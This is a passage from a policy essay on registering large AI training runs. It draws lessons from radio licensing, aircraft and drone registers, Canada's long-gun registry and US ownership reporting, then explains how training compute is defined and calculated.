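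A register of training runs would have less of this trouble as long as an entry gave the developer nothing except compliance. If an early entry brought some advantage, such as a place in the queue for electricity, developers might file for runs they never expected to carry out. Even without such an advantage, companies change their plans, so a register that takes advance notices will fill up with entries for abandoned runs. The simplest remedy is to have each entry lapse on a set date unless the developer confirms that the run has begun.

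### Finding an unlicensed station

Some broadcasters never apply for a licence. In *United States v. Gregg* (S.D. Tex. 1934), the government sued to stop the Voice of Labor, an unlicensed station that had been broadcasting since August 1933. Investigators can trace such a station by its signal, which others must be able to receive if the station is to have an audience.

Investigators find a transmitter by direction-finding. The strength of the signal in certain antennas depends on which way they point, so turning one shows the direction the signal comes from. One bearing gives a line on the map, and a second, taken from somewhere else, gives another line that crosses it at the transmitter. Suppose two vans are parked 10 kilometres apart, and the signal makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line between them at the first van and 45 degrees at the second. The distance from the first van is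 then

10 × sin 45° ÷ sin 105° ≈ 7.3 kilometres.

An error of one degree in the first van's bearing would put the estimate off by about 130 metres, and reflections from hills and buildings can increase the error. The investigators drive closer and repeat the measurement until they reach the right building. Fixed receivers can also locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them, because a radio wave takes a millionth of a second to travel 300 metres.

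Investigators seldom have to search the whole spectrum, because a licensed station that loses listeners to interference has a strong reason to report it. WGN, for example, went to court at its own expense. From the station's complaint, the authority knows the frequency and roughly where to look before it sends anyone out.

Finding an illegal, or "pirate", station may not keep it off the air, because an operator who loses one cheap transmitter can buy another. In 2020 Congress raised the maximum penalty for pirate broadcasting in the United States to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, and made landlords liable if they knowingly let a pirate use their building. In 2023, after the limit had been adjusted for inflation, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the Federal Radio Commission in 1934, fined the operators of a station in Queens, New York, about $2.3 million.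 A fine that large is harder to collect than to impose when the operator runs the station out of an apartment.

### When too many people ignore the rule

Citizens' band (CB) radio gave Americans a cheap way to talk over a few kilometres without training or an examination. The FCC required each user to hold a licence and identify themselves on the air by call sign. In the 1970s lorry drivers took up CB to find fuel during the oil crisis and to warn one another about speed traps, and millions of others followed.

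Hundreds of thousands of people applied for CB licences in some months of 1976, more than the FCC could easily process, and many others never applied. Users went by nicknames instead of call signs. The FCC had cut the fee from $20 to $4 in 1975, and abolished it at the start of 1977. It also let applicants use a temporary call sign while they waited. The register remained far from complete despite these changes. Congress changed the law in 1982, and the FCC ended individual licences in April 1983. It kept the limits on power and the rules for equipment, which it could enforce partly through manufacturers and shops.

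Inspectors could hear CB users as easily as any other station, but users were hard to track down because their sets were weak, moved about in cars and transmitted for only seconds at a time. Finding one user cost far more than the harm that user did. Inspectors also had fewer complaints to work from, because CB users shared their channels and nobody had an exclusive frequency to defend, although neighbours did complain when a powerful set spoiled their television picture.

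The number of large training runs alone is unlikely to overwhelm a register, because only a few companies can afford such a run. The bigger difference from radio is that one company's run does not interfere with another's, so a rival would not detect an unregistered run through static on its own equipment. The rival may still want to report the run, if only because it has accepted the burden of a rule that a competitor has dodged. But it would have to learn of the run from former employees, suppliers or the few signs visible from outside a data centre.

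## Aircraft: keeping a register true over time

CB users used nicknames to hide their identities, but an aircraft has its registration number painted on its side, and an official at any airport can check it against the register. As a result, few airliners fly unregistered. Aircraft registers have had much more trouble with entries that became false after filing, and with some that were false from the start.

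### Nationality, owner and airworthiness

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind most international aviation rules, an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it. It must display that country's mark, such as N for the United States or G for Britain, and cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. The country of registration also certifies that the aircraft is airworthy and must tell other governments who owns it if they ask.

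The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the world's largest aircraft register, with roughly 300,000 aircraft. Each entry gives the aircraft's number and description and the owner's name and address. The FAA uses the entries to send out safety notices and to respond when a flight is overdue. The register does not record who operates an aircraft, so an inspector has to ask the owner who was flying a leased jet. A training register that listed only the owners of clusters would similarly miss developers who rent their chips.

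Congress created the American aircraft register in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which also required the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness and to examine pilots. Because registration and safety approval began together, we can't use aviation to judge whether a register leads to stronger oversight. Today an aircraft must be registered before it can get an airworthiness certificate, and it needs both to fly.

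The FAA has little discretion over registration. It must register an aircraft if the owner is eligible, which generally means an American citizen, permanent resident or company. GAO's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) reports that officials said they could not refuse to register an aircraft just because its owner was under American sanctions.

### How a third of the records went wrong

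By 2010 the FAA had about 357,000 aircraft on its register and believed that roughly a third of the records were inaccurate. According to the FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the usual causes were that owners had sold or scrapped the aircraft, moved or died, and nobody had told the FAA. About 17,000 aircraft had been listed as "sale reported" for more than six months.

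Owners already had to report such changes, and the FAA had tried reminding them. From 1970 to 1978 it required an annual report. From 1980 it wrote to owners it had not heard from in three years, but many of the letters came back undelivered. The FAA could revoke the registration of an owner who didn't answer, but a buyer might still be flying the aircraft, so it kept the entry to avoid giving the same number to another aircraft. Eventually the form told owners that they need not reply if nothing had changed. After that, the FAA couldn't tell from an owner's silence whether nothing had changed or the aircraft had been scrapped decades earlier.

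Some owners and companies suggested fining people who ignored the letters. The FAA replied that it could already impose such penalties and that they would not solve the problem.

### Registrations that expire

The FAA made every registration temporary. Between October 2010 and the end of 2013, it ended all existing registrations in stages. Owners who wanted to keep flying had to register again and then renew every three years, for $5 each time. If an owner did nothing, the FAA could now cancel the entry.

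Before choosing three years, the FAA estimated what different renewal periods would achieve.

| Renewal period | Records expected to be wrong | Share of register | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the old system) | 132,100 | 36.5 per cent | $8.4 million |
| Seven years | 68,900 | 21.7 per cent | $7.5 million |
| Five years | 37,600 | 12.5 per cent | $13.8 million |
| Three years | 18,800 | 5.7 per cent | $29.9 million |

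On these figures, shortening the period from seven years to five costs about $200 for each wrong record it prevents, and shortening it again to three costs about $860 for each. Most of the expense comes from the number of aircraft. A register of large training runs would have far fewer entries, so requiring confirmation every few months would be affordable.

Airlines and lenders worried that one missed form could ground an aircraft. In response, the FAA promised to send two reminders, the first of them six months before a registration expires. It also keeps a cancelled number out of use for five years in case the old aircraft is still flying.

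The register shrank by 20 per cent, from 360,055 aircraft in 2010 to 286,989 at the end of 2020, which the FAA (2022) attributes mainly to the new rule. The work took years, and in March 2013 the FAA still had 36,803 expired registrations to deal with, according to *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear* in the magazine Flying.

AVweb's *Where Have All the Homebuilts Gone?* examined why the number of registered amateur-built aircraft fell from just over 33,000 at the end of 2011 to under 28,000 two years later, although people were finishing about 1,000 new ones a year. Most of the missing aircraft had not existed for decades. The FAA did remove some real ones, since owners restored 335 homebuilts to the register in 2019. The FAA had been calculating the accident rate by dividing accidents by registered aircraft, so the old rate was too low and seemed to jump after the clean-up.

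A register can keep a record of the entries it removes. The FAA's *Aircraft Registration* page offers the public a file of deregistered aircraft alongside the current list. A training register would need a similar file, because people may go on using a model long after its developer stops renewing the entry.

Expiry catches owners who have stopped responding, but it does little to correct inaccurate information from those who still respond. A 2013 audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, found that the FAA did not compare the new forms with its original records (*FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security*). GAO later found that in 2018 about 25,000 owners' addresses, or 9 per cent, did not match postal records. It also found that five aircraft stayed on the register until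 2019, although the FAA had revoked their registrations in 1971.

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to lengthen the renewal period to seven years for private, non-commercial aircraft. The FAA can't tell from its records which aircraft those are, so in January 2023 it extended the period for all aircraft. It estimated the saving at about $560,000 a year, mostly in owners' time, and identified no new costs, though in a 2010 table it had linked a seven-year period to almost four times as many wrong records as a three-year one. The FAA can now demand a new form early if it finds a mistake. The change also extended certificates already in force, so hardly any came up for renewal between early 2023 and 2026, and it is too soon to know how much less accurate the records have become.

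### Applications that nobody checks

The FAA received about 71,000 applications in 2018. According to GAO, staff check that the form is complete, that the applicant has signed a statement of eligibility, and that the bill of sale follows from the previous one. They do not ask for a date of birth or a driving licence, and they do not try to detect deliberate fraud at that stage. The $5 fee has not changed since 1964 and does not cover the cost of processing the form.

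Congress asked for identity numbers in 1988. The FAA dropped the idea in 2005, partly because adding personal data would have meant restricting access to public records that buyers and sellers rely on. A computer system can now show different fields to different users, which makes that conflict easier to resolve.

In a 2017 case, somebody registered an aircraft to a company with two members, using a stolen identity for one and "John Doe" for the other. The registration stood for about a year, until drug investigators looked into aircraft flying abroad. In another case, an aircraft broker forged documents for more than 20 aircraft he did not own and used them to get a $3 million bank loan. One of the real owners could not fly for two years because the register listed his aircraft under the broker's name.

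GAO searched the register for warning signs, such as an owner under sanctions or an address belonging to an agent who receives legal papers for many companies. It found at least one in over 17,000 registrations. About 90 per cent of these had only one, and a warning sign does not prove fraud. The FAA revoked 51 registrations between 2010 and 2018, and over 40 of these enforcement actions involved one company that did not legally exist.

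### Owners behind companies and trusts

A true entry can also fail to help an investigator. In 2018 GAO counted 54,549 aircraft registered to limited liability companies and about 2,300 registered to likely shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. The FAA does not ask who ultimately owns these companies, whereas New York's AI law requires developers to name their main owners.

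Foreigners who are not eligible to register an aircraft can use a trust. The foreign owner transfers legal title to an American trustee, often a bank, and the trustee registers the aircraft in its own name. This is legal, and many owners do it for ordinary business reasons such as financing. The DOT Office of Inspector General estimated in 2013 that about 5,600, or 54 per cent, of the aircraft in such trusts had incomplete records, which often did not identify the real owner or operator.

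The FAA let trustees keep the information themselves as long as they could produce it within 48 hours. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees* (2014) reports a test of this arrangement. Auditors asked the five largest trustees about 47 aircraft they held for foreigners, and the trustees could not supply the owner's identity and location for 35 of them. One trustee demanded a subpoena first, and those that did answer took nearly two months. AI developers might likewise prefer to keep the details of a run themselves and hand them over on request. An authority that agreed to this would have to make regular test requests, or it would find out only in an emergency that nobody had the records.

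Other laws sometimes fill the gap. A large American bank became trustee of an aircraft for a Lebanese politician in 2006. Financial rules required the bank to learn more about its client, and it discovered that a terrorist organisation backed the politician. The bank resigned as trustee, which ended the registration.

GAO made 15 recommendations in 2020, and the FAA agreed with all of them. GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024) still listed 12 as open. Congress then ordered the FAA to carry out ten of those. As of GAO's latest updates, in December 2025, the FAA had completed four of the 15 and part of a fifth. For those four, it carried out a risk assessment (which counted as two), developed a strategy based on it, and made old files searchable. It had not yet issued the rules that would let it collect proof of identity, verify eligibility and raise the fee. Its new online system uses an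 outside service to check applicants but doesn't permanently save most of what they submit.

### Checking registration at the point of use

Despite these faults in the American register, an airline would find it very hard to operate an unregistered airliner. Lenders and insurers want to see the registration papers. Aircraft on international flights must carry their registration and airworthiness certificates, and inspectors at foreign airports can ask for them. In flight, a transponder (a radio that replies to air traffic control) sends a code that the country of registration assigned to the aircraft. Most airliners also broadcast their position about once a second, and hobbyists around the world collect and publish the signals. By 2010 the FAA had a system that combined the register with radar and flight plans to show officials the registration status of each aircraft with a filed flight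 plan.

Criminals sometimes copy a valid registration number onto a second aircraft, which GAO calls a cloned registration. Investigators can detect a clone when the same identity appears in two places or when the serial number on the airframe doesn't match the register entry.

These checks depend on accurate records. In 2010 police in California handcuffed John and Martha King, well known for their pilot-training videos, after their Cessna was mistaken for a stolen aircraft that had once had the same registration number. Flying magazine called it the most prominent case of confusion over what had happened to old registration numbers.

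They also depend on who does the checking. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia put hundreds of leased foreign airliners on its own register while they were still registered abroad. Bermuda and Ireland, where many of them were registered, suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. The airliners largely stopped flying to countries that would not accept the double registration, but they kept flying inside Russia, where the inspectors worked for the government that had issued the papers.

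A training register could use the same idea by requiring data centres to check for a registration number before starting a customer's large run. This would work best where the developer rents its chips from another company, because a developer with its own data centre would be checking its own registration, much as Russia did.

### Drones and Remote ID

Small drones avoid nearly all of these checks. They take off from parks and gardens without flight plans and normally carry no transponder, and nobody on the ground can read the registration number on one in flight.

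In December 2015, with heavy Christmas drone sales expected, the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register if they flew drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds. Registration took a few minutes online and cost $5, and one number covered all of a person's drones. Nearly 300,000 owners registered within a month. By February 2016 the FAA had more registered drone owners than registered piloted aircraft, and by the end of that year it had over 600,000 drone owners. Yet it had expected Americans to buy about 1.6 million drones in 2015 alone. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because some people own several drones and many drones are too light to count. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many owners never registered.

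John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule in court. A 2012 law had barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft. The FAA argued that the rule was not new, because the existing duty to register aircraft had always covered models and the agency had merely chosen not to enforce it. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument and struck down the rule for hobbyists. The FAA offered refunds and let people delete their entries. Seven months after the ruling, Congress restored the duty in the annual defence law. The register had grown quickly without a secure legal basis, and the FAA had to ask people who had left to rejoin.

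A number on a drone helps the police only once they have the drone, usually after a crash. The FAA therefore added Remote ID, which it began to enforce in March 2024. Most drones that need registration must now broadcast an identifying code, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only officials can match the code to a name.

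GAO reported in 2024 that local police forces knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had not finished the tool they would need to look up a drone's owner. The register then held roughly 800,000 drones. Registrations expire after three years, so the total leaves out drones whose owners gave up the hobby, or still fly but forgot to renew. Nobody has a reliable count of the drones that should be registered and aren't. Remote ID could help produce one if researchers used radar or cameras to count the drones over an area and compared that count with the Remote ID signals they received. Some of the drones that sent no signal would be exempt, and for the rest somebody would still have to find the pilot.

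## When a register led to stronger oversight, and when it did not

The FAA added Remote ID after registration alone proved of little use for drones in flight. Advocates of registration as a minimum requirement expect AI rules to grow in a similar way, but older registers did not lead to stronger oversight often enough to support that expectation.

### The four domains side by side

American and European rules on chemicals differ so much that they have separate rows here.

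| Register | Who files | Compliance | Main form of evasion | Who checks | Oversight that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials (US) | Sponsors | About 70 per cent of trials past their deadline had results in 2026 | Vague entries; late or missing results | FDA, seldom; outside researchers, often | Duty to report results (2007); detailed rule (2017); no fines |
| Chemical sites (US) | Companies that hold or release listed chemicals | At least 36 per cent of sites missing from the 1988 pollution inventory | Not filing, often through ignorance | EPA, rarely; DHS, only at high-risk sites | More data sharing after West; anti-terrorism scheme lapsed in 2023 |
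| Chemical substances (EU) | Makers and importers | Most dossiers that ECHA checked lacked required data | Complete forms with weak evidence | ECHA, 23.5 per cent of dossiers by the end of 2025 | Legal minimum for checks rose from 5 to 20 per cent |
| Radio stations (US, 1912–27) | Station owners | Probably near-complete; at least 18 per cent on unauthorised frequencies by 1927 | Ignoring the terms of the entry | Commerce Department; rival stations, by listening | A commission that could refuse licences (1927) |
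| Aircraft (US) | Owners | Few unregistered airliners; about a third of records wrong in 2010 | Outdated entries; hidden owners | Airports, lenders and insurers; FAA, for completeness | Safety rules came in the same 1926 law; entries that expire (2010) |

The compliance figures can't rank the registers, because a missing trial result, an absent factory and an old address are different failures.

### Which came first

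Radio comes closest to the order that advocates have in mind, with a register first and stronger powers later. The US government had a list of stations from 1912 and gained the power to refuse them licences in 1927. Smaller changes followed the registration of chemicals and satellites. The EU raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check after early checks found serious gaps, and the ITU's members added launch deadlines after governments filed for satellites that nobody built. But these changes mostly improved the filings and gave officials little new control over who makes chemicals or launches satellites.

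In other cases, governments introduced the register and the controls together. The 1926 law that created the American aircraft register also provided for safety ratings, and the Chemical Weapons Convention introduced declarations and inspections at the same time. DHS began collecting questionnaires and approving security plans under a single scheme. These governments had already decided to control the activity and needed a list of whom to inspect.

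Strict controls on clinical trials came decades before the public register, which mostly let outsiders see work that the FDA could already stop. The American pollution inventory also came after regulation. The EPA had been regulating factories' air and water pollution since the 1970s, and the inventory set no limit on emissions.

An American register of training runs would have to follow the same sequence as radio, because no federal agency has a licensing system for runs. The European Union's AI Act contains both the duty to notify and the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model. If Europe ends up controlling AI more strictly than the United States, registration will have contributed little to the difference.

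### Looking for a cause

Most of the big expansions of oversight came after a disaster or a scandal. Congress created the chemical inventories after Bhopal and the duty to report trial results after the Vioxx and Paxil controversies. The crisis in 1926 was only radio interference, but voters heard it at home. Yet the explosion in West, Texas, led to few new rules. One difference may be that a radio bill was already before Congress when the interference grew, and the large broadcasters wanted it. Perhaps a crisis expands oversight most when it speeds up a law that influential people already support.

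Radio also differed from clinical trials in that the people harmed by a violation noticed it. Licensed stations that lost listeners because of an offender complained or sued, as WGN did. No rival lost business when a university failed to post its trial results, and patients could not know what they were missing. Academics and campaigners complained on the patients' behalf, with modest success.

People registered when outsiders demanded proof of registration. Medical journals demanded it for clinical trials, and lenders, insurers and foreign airports demand it for airliners. McKernon and colleagues want business customers to do the same for AI by checking that a model is registered. Such demands increase registration, but there is little sign that they lead to stricter laws. An editor or a bank wants to see a valid registration number and may not care what else the state does with it. The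 2007 trials law did follow the journals' rule, but senators had introduced a bill months before the rule took effect.

Paid checkers had a clearer effect. ECHA's staff read dossiers, counted the bad ones and published the count, and the legal minimum for checks then quadrupled. After estimating how many of its records were wrong, the FAA made registrations expire. Both agencies had someone responsible for checking who could measure the problem. But the FAA, whose fee doesn't cover its costs, has been slow to act on GAO's recommendations about fraud. New York's plan to charge large AI developers for its register's costs looks sensible by comparison.

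The remaining factor, the legal power to refuse or stop an activity, is a poor explanation for stronger oversight because it is a large part of what stronger oversight means. Its absence did matter in radio, where Hoover's court defeats led to the disorder that Congress then had to fix. The power was not enough for DHS, which could shut down a chemical site but did not look for sites that had never filed.

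### How little four cases can prove

These five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four domains can cover at most four of them. A reader who thinks crises matter most and one who credits organised interests can both explain the 1927 Act convincingly.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because these registers are large and left plenty of records, and few people study registers that failed in their first years. Suppose governments set up 100 registers and 30 led to stronger oversight. If 50 of the other 70 closed early and nobody wrote about them, a researcher would find 30 successes among 50 registers, a success rate of 60 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent.

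A fairer test would list every registration duty that one legislature created in, say, the 1970s and follow each until it grew, stayed the same or disappeared. It would also need a comparison with industries that got strict rules without a register. Without such a test, it helps to look at registers that governments deliberately cut back, although the two best-known examples are also unusually large.

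### Canada's long-gun register

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required every gun owner to hold a licence and to register each gun, including ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. The government told Parliament that the programme's net cost would be $2 million, according to *The long-gun registry* (2006), which Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada published under a later government that wanted to abolish the register. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) put the actual net cost of licensing and registration at $946 million by March 2005. Revenue had covered less than a tenth of the total cost before revenue was deducted.

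Many owners did file. According to a government statement on openparliament.ca from around the start of 2004, there were almost 2 million licensed owners and almost 7 million registered guns. But to encourage people to register before the deadline at the end of 2002, the government had accepted incomplete descriptions, expecting to correct them when a gun changed hands. By October 2004, officials or volunteers had verified only 27 per cent of the guns. When almost 142,000 of the others then changed owners and were checked for the first time, 12 per cent of the certificates needed a corrected make and 3 per cent a corrected serial number. Only 0.1 per cent had the wrong legal class, which determines what licence the owner needs.

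The agency could do little with the entries it had. Between July and October 2005 it revoked 2,653 certificates because owners' licences had expired, but it did not know what had become of 62 per cent of the guns. It had no mandate to enforce the revocations, and the police did not have to tell it when they seized a gun. The Auditor General of Canada also complained that the agency reported how many forms it processed without showing any effect on deaths or injuries. The programme's defenders needed such evidence because it had cost so much more than promised.

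Canada's *Ending the Long-gun Registry Act* (2012) abolished the duty to register long guns and ordered officials to destroy the records. Long-gun owners still need a licence, which officials can refuse, so licensing outlasted the simpler duty to register. Owners must still register restricted and prohibited guns, such as handguns. Quebec went to court to save its share of the data and won at first, according to an audit by the RCMP, the federal police. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2015 and later started its own register.

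### The American register of company owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to help police identify the people behind shell companies. The act required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, who controlled them or owned at least 25 per cent of them. Twenty-three kinds of organisation were exempt, largely because they already answered to a regulator or reported similar information elsewhere.

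In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies as well. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found that this exempted over 99 per cent of the entities previously required to report. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information it held about Americans, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

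The Treasury's reason was the burden on honest businesses. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites estimates that the law would cover 32.6 million businesses and cost them nearly $30 billion over the first two years, or roughly $900 each. That would not ruin most firms, but it gave millions of people a reason to dislike a law that mainly benefited investigators.

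GAO doubts that other records can fill the gap, because states often collect the names of managers or directors, who may not be the real owners. It recommended that the Treasury look for ways to reduce the risk, but the Treasury disagreed. Even narrower exemptions can cause problems. After Britain began requiring ownership information in 2016, experts suspected that criminals there had switched to kinds of entity that did not have to report, according to an earlier GAO report.

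On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the 2025 and 2026 rules. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that they accuse FinCEN of rewriting the Act and say the planned deletion would break federal record-keeping rules. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) argues that the exemption makes the law "nearly useless" and hurts state investigations. The new rule has been in force since 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

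Congress never repealed the ownership law, but the law lets the Treasury exempt more classes of company if it finds that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree. A president ended the American reports on AI training with one signature, and the chemical anti-terrorism scheme lapsed on its expiry date. In Canada, opponents of registration had to win a vote in Parliament, and did not do so until 2012. An AI register would probably last longest under a statute with no expiry date and only a narrow power to grant exemptions.

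A register of large training runs would avoid angering millions of small filers. But its few filers would be very rich and could afford lawyers and lobbyists, so it isn't obvious that the register would be safer from opposition.

### The fear of a first step

Opponents of gun registers often say that registration leads to confiscation. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, takes this worry seriously and treats it as a question of probability. A first step is risky if it materially raises the chance that other people will later take a further step that one opposes. This is true even if a clear line separates the two steps, because others may not stop at it.

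Volokh describes six ways registration could lead to confiscation, and finds only two of them fairly plausible. A list makes confiscation easier because the police know which homes to search, and an entry on it might give them legal grounds for a search. In the other four, registration might make owning a gun look like a privilege, be one of many changes that each seem too small to fight, give gun-control groups momentum, or discourage people from buying guns and so leave fewer owners to vote against a ban.

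Both routes have a counterpart in AI. Licensing would cost less to introduce if officials already knew the name of every large developer and the location of its clusters, and a register entry might help justify an inspection. Discouraging buyers seems a much less likely route, since having to fill in a form will hardly deter a company from a large training run.

McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they advise against attaching licences to it. Yet they say it could enable licensing, audits, mandatory off switches and, in an extreme case, pauses in development. These positions are consistent, because they want such measures only if evidence shows a need. But a developer who opposes licensing in all circumstances still has grounds for concern, because the register would make licensing easier whatever its designers intended.

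Volokh points out that this sort of fear can block a first step that most people would consider worthwhile, and suggests firm legal limits as one remedy. A registration law could, for instance, restrict what officials may do with the entries. The disclaimer about licensing in the June 2026 executive order on voluntary model testing offers this kind of reassurance. According to the Hoover Institution, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft that the president had withdrawn. A limit in a statute would be harder to undo than one in an executive order.

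The older cases give only a little support to the fear that a register leads to stricter control. Radio went from a register to real licences. But Canada destroyed its list of long guns, then in 2020 banned about 1,500 models of assault-style firearm, including some it no longer registered. A government that wants strict control can evidently impose it without a register, even if enforcement is harder.

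### The fear of a substitute

Other critics worry that a government will set up a register and regard the job as done. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that technologies companies present as protecting the public also help those companies steer oversight towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Developers could use a register in the same way, by pointing to their entries whenever somebody proposed compulsory testing.

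In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that detailed rules can encourage box-ticking. A registration form could do the same, since it consists mostly of fields to fill in. They would start with broad safety principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise, adding more detailed rules later. A register could support that plan by showing regulators whom to oversee, but it would not provide the oversight itself.

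Radio offers some evidence for this worry too, since Hoover's informal system weakened the case for a new law until it collapsed.

The usual reply is that a register can't displace stronger oversight that isn't available. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards, which would take months or years to establish. A register could collect information in the meantime. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because three years is long enough to have started on the standards. A government that keeps citing their absence may prefer not to have them.

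Legislators can guard against complacency by requiring the authority to publish each year how many runs it registered, how many entries it checked and what was wrong with them. But officials may neglect reporting duties too. The ownership law requires the Treasury to tell Congress about exempt entities that criminals significantly abuse, and GAO found that the department had taken no steps to address the gaps its own exemption had created.

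## Choosing what must be registered, and when

An authority can't report how many runs it registered until the law defines a run, sets the size above which a run must be registered, and sets a filing date. Those choices also determine how much a developer can lawfully leave out.

### Companies, models, runs or clusters

A legislature could require developers to register themselves, their models or their training runs. It could also require cluster owners to register their hardware.

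Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies. They suggest, for example, a law covering companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. By their count, only five to ten American firms were then building the most advanced systems. A spending test avoids arguments about how to count FLOP, and it still covers a developer that learns to build stronger models with less training. A company-wide law can also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

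But a company's entry, like those in New York's register, contains no information about a particular run. A yearly spending test can also be slow, because a well-funded newcomer could finish a 90-day run before it had a full year's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address which companies a law should cover, though, and they accept that some of its duties might concern particular models. A law could use spending to decide which companies must file and still require them to report each run.

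Registering models suits products on the market, since officials and customers need a name for the model that went wrong. It works less well before release, because a developer can't describe a model's abilities until it has trained the model, and may never offer it to anyone. One run can also lead to several products, such as a full-size model and a cheaper "mini" version.

A developer knows a run's start date, location and planned compute in advance. It is harder to decide where one run ends and the next begins, because developers often train a model in stages, weeks apart and sometimes on different clusters. A workable rule would link a run to any earlier run whose weights it starts from. Officials could then add up the compute across the chain of linked entries.

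Clusters are the easiest of the four to see, and a list of them would help officials look for unregistered runs. But the owner of a cluster often rents it out, and the same chips may be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. It is probably best to register runs, with the developer's name and the cluster's location in each entry, and to use a spending test as a second way to bring companies under the law.

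### Two ways to calculate training compute

A model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter (a weight that the model uses for that token) by a number and adds the result to a running total. That takes two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations, because the computer has to trace the error both to the weights and to the values that each layer received from the one before. So

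C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the example run trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 5.2 × 10^13 tokens. Then

6 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware, as in the first calculation of the example run, and gives the same total:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

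The first method requires details of the model's design, which developers like to keep secret. The second uses facts that a cloud company could confirm without learning how the model works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes this as one of the main advantages of using compute.

The two methods sometimes give different results. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they repeat the whole forward calculation, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more, but the model learns nothing extra. Many AI chips also have a peak speed about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for more precise 16-bit ones, so a registration form has to record which format the developer used.

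Heim and Koessler think the exact method isn't critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. That is fair for the example run, which ends at three times the New York threshold, but the method matters more for runs close to the threshold. The example run performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer stopped it after 28 days, it would have used 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. At 42 per cent utilisation, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, just over it. Nobody can predict utilisation that precisely before training. The simplest solution is to require an entry whenever the developer's estimate comes within, say, a quarter of the threshold.

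### What to count

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, developers used to spend roughly 99 per cent of a model's training compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The rest went on post-training, which adjusts the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples.

Post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Observers whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite in mid-2025 estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute and expected that share to rise. That July, xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. The 6 × N × D formula doesn't suit reinforcement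 learning, because generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token rather than six, and a developer that counted only the attempts it trained on would miss the ones it discarded. The hardware method counts the computation used for every attempt.

Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of a model's compute total. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that somebody would have to keep recalculating the total because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Growth in reinforcement learning has badly weakened the argument that post-training adds little compute. They also report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, which seems a good reason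 to register them. Their objection about recalculating the total still holds for the thousands of small companies that adapt other people's models.

The EU AI Act's preamble takes the broader view and counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning if their purpose is to improve the model before deployment. Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Counting its generation can greatly increase the total for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". A student might, for instance, have 10^11 active parameters and train on 10^13 tokens written by the example model.

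- Training the student takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the tokens takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the teacher only has to run forwards.

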